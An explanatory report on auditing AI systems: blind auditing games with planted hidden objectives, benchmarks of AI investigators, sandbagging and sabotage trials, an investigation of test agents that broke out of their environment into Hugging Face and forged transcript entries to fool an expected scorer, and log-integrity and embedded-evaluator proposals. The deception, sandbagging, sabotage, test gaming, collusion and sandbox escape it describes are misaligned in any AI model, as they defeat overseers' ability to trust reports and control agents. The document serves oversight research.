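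## Blind trials of auditors on models with planted behaviours

When an audit of a real model finds nothing, nobody can tell whether the auditor missed something, because nobody knows everything there was to find. An auditing game avoids this problem by having one team plant a hidden behaviour in a model. Auditors then examine the model without knowing what the behaviour is, and the first team checks their findings against what it planted.

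The share of planted behaviours that auditors find determines how much a clean audit is worth. Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden behaviour, and that auditors find 70% of such behaviours. Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden behaviour, and the auditors catch 70 of these and miss 30. If they never accuse a harmless model, 930 models pass, and 30 of the 930 have a hidden behaviour. A clean audit therefore lowers the risk from 10% to about 3.2%. In general, it leaves a risk of

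prior × (1 − detection rate) / [prior × (1 − detection rate) + (1 − prior)]

where the prior is the chance of a hidden behaviour before the audit. If the auditors found only 20% of hidden behaviours, a clean audit would leave a risk of 8.2%, which is hardly better than no audit at all.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that Anthropic ran with a version of its Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Companies often train chatbots using a reward model, a program that imitates human ratings and scores each answer. The team that planted the behaviour wanted a chatbot that would do whatever it believed reward models score highly, even when users would not want that.

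The team first trained the model on invented documents, such as news articles and research abstracts, about a fictional Oxford study of 52 flaws in reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The team then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the flaws. The model also began to exploit the other five and new flaws described in a prompt, which suggests that it had learned a general objective and not just 47 separate habits. The team also trained it not to disclose the objective.

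Four teams of auditors each had up to about three days to explain a model's odd habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself, and to list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the supposed flaws in reward models and name more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Person-hours until the key discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights and training data | 1.5 |
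| 2 | weights and training data | 31 |
| 3 | weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 |
| 4 | questions and answers only | none after more than 70 hours |

The key discovery was the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the 4.5 million texts in the main set of training data. Team 1 found them with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into "features" and shows which training texts activate each one. The team's only active researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, looked at the features the sentence activated, and found one for flaws in reward models. Team 2 found the same kind of feature after cataloguing the model's strange habits.

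Team 3 used prefilling, which means writing the opening words of the model's answer and letting the model continue. Some of the continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those words, but it first found the relevant documents by searching for an invented person's name, which those documents happened to reuse.

Team 4 could in principle have succeeded too, because the model would describe all 52 flaws if asked about the Oxford study by name, and Team 3 had learned of the study through prompts alone. But Team 4 never came across the study, and identified less than 15% of the behaviours. Marks and colleagues think the team had too many possible explanations to consider. For example, it could not rule out that the developer had directly trained the model to show each behaviour, which the other teams could check in the training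 data.

Team 4 had neither the weights nor the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed. Team 3's success suggests that it was the data, since Team 3 had the weights but only prompted the model. Marks and colleagues later found that an ordinary search of the data by meaning, with Team 1's sentence as the query, ranked an invented document 20th. So outside-the-box access seems to have mattered more here than white-box access. But this training data stated the secret explicitly, which real training data may not do.

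One model and four teams are too few to prove much. The teams differed in size and experience, and only Team 4 came from outside Anthropic. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be Team 4. Three successes in three attempts are also compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true success rate of only 37%. Team 1's time is also misleadingly short. The organisers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but they split it in two after a researcher in New York solved the puzzle before most of the Californian members were awake. Team 1 was therefore certain to have the fastest time.

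### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

Human auditors can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI agent, which can repeat a game with no memory of earlier attempts. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The behaviours included constant flattery, a quiet preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and uncritical praise reserved for researchers from Anthropic.

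Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on example conversations and others on documents that described the behaviour. They also used two methods of training the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. The more effective method reduced confessions to about 1% or 2% of test prompts, according to their post announcing the benchmark.

The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups and had an additional tool in 12 of them. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if another AI model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model in each set-up, or 896 times per set-up.

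| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| nothing | 35.5% |
| text completion, with automatic prompts | 58.0% |
| imitation of users, with automatic prompts | 53.2% |
| prefilling, with automatic prompts | 51.6% |
| any one of those three, without automatic prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

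In text completion, the model continues plain text instead of answering as an assistant. In user imitation, it writes the user's next message. With automatic prompts, another AI model writes many varied inputs for the tool, so the agent doesn't have to think of them.

The three most successful tools are all black-box, but they require more access than most customers have, because a chat app doesn't normally let users write the start of the model's answer or bypass the chat format. One of the tools worked particularly well on the models that praised Anthropic's researchers. When these models imitated users, they often claimed to work at Anthropic. That prompted the agent to compare how the model treated staff from different companies, and it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on models with the weaker training against confession.

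White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training, the same tools lowered the success rate by between three and four percentage points.

How the researchers had trained a model affected the agent's success at least as much as the agent's tools did. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest group of models but only 22.2% of audits of the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points. If a model has a 10% chance of hiding a behaviour before an audit, a clean result lowers that chance to 4.5%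 if the auditor's detection rate is 58%, but only to 8% if it is 22%.

Even these success rates come from lenient scoring, since the agent had ten guesses at a single behaviour. AuditBench also contains no harmless models, so it can't measure false alarms, and an agent would not be penalised for listing ten suspicions about every model.

### When the evidence doesn't help

Some tools clearly revealed a planted behaviour when the researchers examined their output, but did little to help the agent find it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One reason they give is that the agent often left good tools unused. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without automatic prompts. When the agent had prefilling, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have chosen anyway.

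Some tools also misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults. When the agent had Petri's conversations, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them.

The agent also had trouble interpreting the evidence. One planted behaviour was to write programs that pass particular tests without solving the problem. A sparse autoencoder pointed to the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became steadily more enthusiastic over a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for flattery.

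A tool with a poor average can still find things that others miss. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's conversations, the agent noticed that a model deferred to mistaken users, compared with 17 when it had only chat. But it found a bias towards animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs with Petri's conversations, compared with 60 with only chat. An auditor might therefore do better to pool the results of separate investigations with different tools than to rely on the tool with the best average.

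### Models that underperform on purpose

A model might hide an ability rather than a habit by deliberately doing badly on tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Companies decide how many safeguards a model needs partly by testing what it can do, so a sandbagging model could reach the public with too few. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic.

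The planting team prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, scored below their ability on some tests. Baobab, Maple and Yew were harmless, though Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The three or four auditors had 160 person-hours. They read the models' answers, tried different instructions to see whether the scores jumped, and used linear probes to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity.

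The auditors classified one of the five models correctly, whereas calling every model harmless would have got three right. They were more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, and the only model they judged fit for release, Cedar, was a sandbagger. The rules probably inflated their stated confidence, because to win they had to assign a probability of at least 90% to each sandbagger.

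Yew is an example of how the false alarms arose. It was a copy of a small model, padded to look larger, and the auditors already had the original as a trusted reference. They expected a larger model to do better, so its ordinary mistakes looked deliberate to them. In Cedar, the probes correctly indicated deception, but the human auditors did not trust them enough to act on the result.

In a second phase, the auditors had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model repeatedly on one correct worked answer from a test, then ran the test again. They judged two of the five models correctly. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the auditors identified it as underperforming. They also cleared Maple. But they still wrongly suspected Baobab and Yew, and they stopped suspecting Oak, which underperformed only on computer-hacking exercises.

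The auditors ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking exercise, and training it on other subjects did not change its hacking score. Taylor and colleagues later found that training Oak on one worked example would have raised that score by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose Oak.

This training can also improve harmless models. Baobab gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, so the auditors kept suspecting it. A higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. But an auditor who only needs to know how capable a model is doesn't have to settle whether it was hiding ability, because the training brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. The training requires correct answers, which may not exist for open-ended research. Taylor and colleagues also warn that planted underperformance may be easier to remove than underperformance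 that arises by itself.

Frequent false alarms make both a flag and a pass less informative. Suppose the auditors in the opening example also wrongly flag one in five harmless models. They would flag 70 models with a hidden behaviour and 180 without one, so a flagged model would have a 28% chance of having one. The chance that a model that passes has a hidden behaviour would rise from 3.2% to 4%, because fewer harmless models would pass.

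### Three saboteurs who did not hide

Anthropic has also tested the audit it uses before releasing its own models. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to evade an audit. In one test, one of these models was asked to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory and crashing. It deleted the list of warning signs the monitor was meant to look for and reported that the problem was fixed.

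Petri ran about 2,100 test conversations across the three saboteurs and two harmless models. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to examine the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

On its own, the automated audit identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage correctly, but the overall report on the other two left it out. Their average scores did not stand out either, because the harmless models also behaved erratically. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. An audit report should include the worst individual cases, because a few acts of sabotage can barely change an average over thousands of conversations.

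The trial was harder than a real audit in one way, because the two harmless models used for comparison behaved worse than the released version of Sonnet 4.5. If the released version had been used instead, the automated scores would have exposed all three sabotaging models. The trial was easier in that Bowman knew he was looking for sabotage, whereas an auditor on a routine job might read less carefully. A regulator could test this by including a model with a planted behaviour in an auditor's ordinary work without warning, much as the engineers in Gujarat re-checked factories.

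Treutlein and colleagues claim only that the audit can catch overt sabotage. They expect it to be much harder to catch a saboteur whose damage looks like honest mistakes, or one that recognises the audit and behaves well until it is over.

### What O'Neil and Casper want to find out

These trials are relevant to the dispute over how much access auditors need. Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Cathy O'Neil, whose company audits algorithms, replied on her blog, mathbabe, in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024).

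O'Neil thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and leave finding the cause to the engineers who will fix it. An auditor who was also paid for repairs would have an incentive to find problems, or to find only the fixable ones. She sees little value in explanations of how an algorithm reaches its decisions. If a system consistently passes a good set of discrimination tests, how it does so doesn't matter to her. She uses all the historical data she can get on how the system treated real people, so she doesn't rely on guessing which unusual inputs might cause trouble.

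This is a good approach for the housing office's grant system, because an auditor with a complete record of past decisions can compare the approval rates of men and women without seeing the model's weights. But O'Neil's "black box" includes data that companies hand over, sometimes because a regulator insists, and Team 4 in Anthropic's game had no such data. Such records would come close to what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, so the two sides disagree less about access than their titles suggest.

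O'Neil asks whether a system is harming the people it deals with now, while Casper and colleagues also ask what a model might do in circumstances that no record covers. A model that favours Anthropic's researchers will have a clean record if none of them has used it yet, and an unreleased model has no record of real use. Consistently passing a test is also weaker evidence when a model can recognise the test.

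The trials on these less predictable behaviours support neither side completely. AuditBench suggests that black-box tools are currently the most useful to an AI investigator, but the best of them failed in 42% of audits. Taylor and colleagues' auditors caught Cedar only after they were allowed to train it, and Casper and colleagues count training a model as white-box access. But some companies let customers train a model through an API without seeing its weights, so an outside auditor could have that ability without the rest of white-box access.

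### Are natural behaviours harder to find?

These games measure how often auditors find planted behaviours. The detection rates apply to a real model only if behaviours that arise on their own are about as easy to find, and there are reasons to think they could be easier or harder.

Planting can leave traces that make a behaviour unusually easy to find with white-box tools. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each quirk appeared about equally often with each method, but how well white-box tools could detect the quirk still varied greatly. Quirks were often harder to detect when they were worked into the data from the model's original training, which is closer to how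 a natural habit would develop.

But planting a behaviour can also damage a model in ways that make an audit harder. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that some models with planted behaviours repeated themselves in ordinary conversation or could no longer explain their own decisions. They used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words to examine 19 models with the quirks Szablewski and colleagues had studied. The tool worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A natural behaviour in an undamaged model might therefore be easier to read, though a correlation across 19 small models is modest evidence.

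Natural behaviours may also be less well hidden than planted ones. The models in AuditBench and in Marks and colleagues' game were trained not to confess, but a model that acquired a bad behaviour naturally may never have had such training. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model not trained when to underperform may have to work out when to do so in its written reasoning, where an auditor could read it.

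Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested a method on behaviours that nobody had planted. The open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. It showed no sign of this on their ordinary test prompts, and other researchers had needed a large automated search to find prompts that trigger it.

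Kane and colleagues reasoned that a model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already tends towards it, so they trained the model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small, random share of its trainable parameters change. With 5% of those parameters free to change, Qwen's score for false claims about running code was 64% of its score after full training. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had not found, the figure was zero.

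The auditor doesn't need to know which prompts trigger the behaviour, but must think of the behaviour to write the examples. Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. Their result also can't give a detection rate for natural behaviours, because nobody knows how many other such behaviours Qwen has.

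## The Hugging Face investigation: what logs can prove

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. Nobody had planted this behaviour or asked for it. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, in a test environment without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its public products' safeguards. The agents found a way onto the internet and gained control of parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

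An auditor who arrives after such an event has to work from records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned from OpenAI's records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and joined them on contract.

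### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July. On 29 July the two sides agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what they did and why. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went or how well OpenAI had investigated it. They also did not cover the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

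The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six, because OpenAI invited them back twice. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for data but could not retrieve it themselves. They also could not run the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

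OpenAI could delete any non-public information from the published report except a general description of the scope and terms. In return, the investigators could state at the top whether OpenAI had deleted anything important that the text did not acknowledge, and they stated that it had not. OpenAI also limited the published report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.

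The main evidence was a set of transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators checked these against a copy of a message board that the agents had improvised. They drew 100 messages at random, 15 of which concerned the attack, and could match only three of the 15 to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the activity.

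OpenAI then supplied 1,196 more transcripts, chosen by a simple search for use of the board, for a total of about 1,300. In a fresh sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to agents in this larger set. They concluded that these agents were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. With one miss in 100, the true share of messages from other agents could be as high as 4.7% at the usual 95% confidence level, so the sample supports "over 95%" but hardly "well over". A sample of messages also can't reveal agents that joined the attack without posting.

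### From one attacker to 700

The first public accounts described something simpler. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) quoted Hugging Face blaming "an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face's later reconstruction, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions and refers to "the agent". OpenAI's statement of 21 July (2026) described a combination of models seeking test solutions but did not say how many agents took part.

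The transcripts and messages showed that about 1,200 agents, each meant to work alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent handed out around a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. Hugging Face would have had difficulty seeing this from its side, because hundreds of agents sharing tools and stolen passwords can look like one busy attacker.

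The investigators also reached a different conclusion about the motive. ExploitGym asks an agent to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into a program through a specified weakness. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, so they no longer needed to steal answers. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. In fact, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

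OpenAI's own technical report, published the same day, still describes the agents as looking for solutions. The agents downloaded private files from Hugging Face for CyberGym, a similar benchmark, but those files could have held answers, clues about scoring or both, so the download doesn't show which the agents were after. The order of events is better evidence, because agents that could already produce every answer had little reason to steal them. Their written reasoning supports the same conclusion, though the 700 agents may not all have had the same motive.

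OpenAI's report covers events that the outside investigators had no mandate to examine. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym agents that were using an internal server as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic took that server down. OpenAI paused its hacking tests and resumed them on 7 July. So OpenAI had relevant records, and staff had read some of them, before the agents reached Hugging Face. OpenAI admits that early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and could not check this claim.

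The OpenAI report is also incomplete because it omits the prompt OpenAI's researchers gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues say the instructions clearly told each agent to use only the specified weakness.

### False entries in the record

The agents expected a scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to change them. Some made a transcript show a false command or result. The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, a command that should have printed REAL appears to have printed SPOOFTEST.

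The agent confirmed this in its reasoning when it later remarked that the trick had worked. The investigators found no agent trying to falsify its reasoning, perhaps because the agents didn't expect the scorer to read it.

The investigators' first search for deception missed the false entries, and they found examples only when they followed up on its results. On their third visit, they searched every transcript for tampering. That search missed a case they already knew about, so they expect the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%.

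All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. A more skilful forgery would look like an honest entry, and they accept that they may have missed some. They argue that agents capable of large, invisible forgeries would probably have left half-successful attempts behind, and they found none. The argument is sensible, but it relies on a search that is known to miss things.

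OpenAI's report seems to conflict with this finding. It states that no tampering OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", yet the investigators saw false results in the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors use records other than those transcripts, but neither report explains the discrepancy.

The investigators found no sign that agents had rewritten earlier entries. However, by 19 July agents had gained administrator control of the computers that ran the message board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so agents could have changed or deleted messages before then. Wijk and colleagues think this is unlikely but can't rule it out.

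### AI agents as readers of logs

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If a typical one had 3 million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read it and about a hundred working years to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

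The AI readers made mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, the AI reader's summary did not make the deception clear.

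GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. This resembles the old arrangement in Gujarat, where factories picked their own auditors. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis but doubt they would have detected any.

They had little choice, since OpenAI controlled access to both the records and the model used to read them. The model's safety filters hindered the work until OpenAI lifted them. Hugging Face had run into the same problem. Elastic, a software company, reports that filters on commercial models blocked the forensic material, so Hugging Face rebuilt the timeline with its own AI agents. An auditor could likewise run another developer's open-weight model on a computer at the audited company's offices, without sending the transcripts anywhere.

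The investigators had no estimate of how much tampering their readers missed. The auditor should also test the reader by adding known acts of tampering to copies of the transcripts and counting how many the reader finds. If the reader found 16 of 20 planted acts, a count of 96 real cases would suggest a total of about 120. This estimate would hold only for tampering that was about as easy to spot as the planted acts.

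### What a usable log needs

The system under audit must not be able to reach the log. Agents in the July tests could edit some logs inside their own workspace, and several did. OpenAI's transcripts came from a separate mechanism that protected entries once they were written, but this did not help when an agent falsified a result before the mechanism recorded it. The recording equipment must therefore also be outside the agent's reach, for instance at the point where the agent's traffic enters the wider network.

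Most of the transcripts were also missing some activity, partly because the agents' workspaces occasionally reset and wiped the recent record. Some transcripts stopped early. The investigators believe they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Numbering every entry in order would at least let an auditor see where entries were missing. The first 285 transcripts contained little of the attack, so the auditor, not the operator, should choose which entries to read.

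Each entry also needs an exact time. The transcripts gave only approximate start and end times, so the investigators had to estimate other times from moments when an agent saw a clock. One act of tampering seemed to predate the message board, and they suspect their estimated time was wrong. Such errors could mislead an auditor about the agents' motive, because the conclusion about motive depends on the agents having had the flags before they attacked.

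The last requirement is a second source, such as network records or the victim's own logs. OpenAI established its agents' role this way. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in and that an OpenAI server appeared in its own investigation. Hugging Face also had its own reasons to get the facts right. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

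A second source is useful only if it is independent of the first. Hugging Face reconstructed the 17,600 actions in its timeline from logs that the attacking agents had left on another computer. If the agents had falsified those logs, the timeline could have repeated the falsehoods.

### Chaining the entries together

A hash chain makes it possible to detect later changes to a log. It uses a hash function H to produce the same kind of short code that attested hardware uses to identify a model. The log stores a code with each entry, calculated from the entry and the code before it:

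h_i = H(h_(i−1), x_i)

Here x_i is the entry and h_i is its code. The first entry uses an agreed starting value, h_0. The table shows a three-entry log before and after someone changes the second entry. The codes are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Original entry | Original code | Entry after the change | Recalculated code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 agent starts task | 7c1a | 14:02 agent starts task | 7c1a |
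| 14:03 agent contacts outside server | e930 | 14:03 agent installs software | 19df |
| 14:05 agent ends task | 4b52 | 14:05 agent ends task | a806 |

The third entry is the same in both versions, but its code differs because it is calculated partly from the second entry's code. If a forger changes only the text, the code no longer matches, but if the forger also recalculates all the codes, the log is consistent and only someone who already holds the code 4b52 can tell that it has changed. The operator therefore has to send the latest code to an outsider at regular intervals, say every ten minutes. The outsider doesn't need to see any entries. A forger can still rewrite entries made since the last code was sent.

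If OpenAI had chained the message board in this way, the investigators could have checked whether anyone changed it before 20 July. They also relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted. Codes deposited while the agents were running would have let them test this claim.

But a chain does not show that an entry was true when the system wrote it, or that the log is complete. Only a second source can reveal either problem. The 96 transcripts with false entries would probably have passed the check, because the agents falsified the results before the system recorded them. The check would also miss an event that nobody recorded, because that event never had a code in the chain.

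### How independent the inquiry was

In an online discussion, one critic praised the investigators' work but objected that OpenAI was getting credit for an independent inquiry without undergoing one. The critic argued that METR's and Redwood's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The investigators partly concede this. They write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected their judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating deletions, but they stand by their conclusions.

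In OpenAI's favour, it supplied much more data when the investigators showed that the first set was incomplete, and it published its own account alongside a report that contradicted it on the motive. The terms limited the investigators' questions more than their conclusions. They examined how the agents behaved, which is an audit of a model. An audit of the company would be needed to examine why staff let the tests continue after the alarm of 27 June, which only OpenAI has explained.

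OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The investigators could not test this claim because the terms of the investigation excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. METR had already documented 44 incidents at several companies in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Those incidents varied in kind, so they don't refute OpenAI's claim, but they are a reason to let outsiders investigate whether there is a wider pattern.

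The same article sets out what METR thinks a full investigation of causes would need.

| What METR asks for | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| the ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| complete transcripts or copies of the test environments | transcripts of most of the relevant activity from 7 to 13 July |
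| interviews with staff | conversations with nine researchers |
| searches of the training data for similar incidents | nothing, as training was out of scope |
| weeks or months | six days on site |

For greater certainty, METR would also have researchers remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI, which has looked into the causes itself, reports that cheating and attempts to probe the test environment became more common during the research model's training, and that training sometimes rewarded them. No outsider has verified this account or checked whether the planned remedies address the problem.

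### The case against handing over complete logs

Complete logs of this incident would be dangerous if they leaked. The message board held working passwords, private data from Hugging Face and instructions for exploiting software flaws. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the server, and used them to regain administrator control. Anyone who stole the full logs could have tried something similar. Companies also have trade secrets to protect, and OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting quotations from the agents' reasoning. Sharing logs from a public chatbot would also expose users' private conversations.

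Reading the logs at the company's offices avoids most of these risks, but it makes the auditors' work harder. Wijk and colleagues did much of their writing after leaving, when they could no longer check the logs. In places they admit they have lost track of which agent a statement came from, or can't remember which searches they ran on the first visit.

An operator could also prepare a copy for outside use that replaces each password or name with a label. If the same password always had the same label, auditors could still follow it from one agent to the next. The operator would keep the full version, and an outsider would hold its latest hash. If someone disputed a removal, a court or regulator could inspect the original and use the hash to confirm that it had not changed.

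## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to internal systems and staff. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in spent six days at OpenAI after the attack was over. An embedded evaluator could have been there in June, when OpenAI's agents first misused an internal server. A permanent presence might substitute for surprise, since few companies could keep up a deception for months if evaluators had unrestricted access. The agreements of 2026 rarely gave evaluators that much access.

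### METR's pilot

In February and March 2026, METR tried out a form of inside access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes access to the companies' most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how the companies used those models themselves. METR judged it plausible that the agents the companies used internally had both the ability and a motive to set up a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps working without any human knowing.

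Tests of public products could hardly have supported that conclusion, because whether agents could run unnoticed depends on what permissions a company gives them and who monitors them, and customers can't see either. The finding concerns what agents could have done, and METR did not claim that any had done it.

The pilot also used a questionnaire. Its weakness is that the company writes the answers, but evaluators can compare them with later ones. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI supplied updated answers on key claims from the pilot when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. If an answer has changed, the evaluator can ask why, but a false answer that stayed the same would raise no suspicion.

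METR lists a three-week exercise, published in March, in which one of its staff attacked part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its internal agents. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for similar work from 21 July to 11 August. The testers found previously unknown weaknesses at both companies. They could not have done this work without inside access, because the monitoring they were trying to evade exists only within the companies.

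CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms of the OpenAI visit. The two researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on its devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The researchers could not independently disclose what it removed. OpenAI says it has repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. A permanent evaluator could check them by repeating the attacks a month later.

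### The pledges of September 2026

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and Anthropic pledged to host some with employee-level access. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised on 12 September to match that pledge. "Employee-level" is vague because employees' access depends on their jobs.

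Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed a letter that tried to define the phrase. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and rooms as the senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, and to be able to talk candidly and one-to-one with relevant employees. Evaluators should have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. Companies could redact only to protect intellectual property, customers' data, privacy, security and public safety, and only for a limited time. The letter also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues when the findings are unflattering.

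GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the same week, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. The assessment would begin with how companies monitor their internal agents, what permissions those agents have, and whether the models behave as intended.

OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is ordinary practice for security flaws, since early publication would help attackers. The case for delay is much weaker if an assessor finds that managers ignored one of the company's safety rules, because attackers cannot exploit that finding.

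### Six METR staff at Anthropic

Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture as exceptions. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

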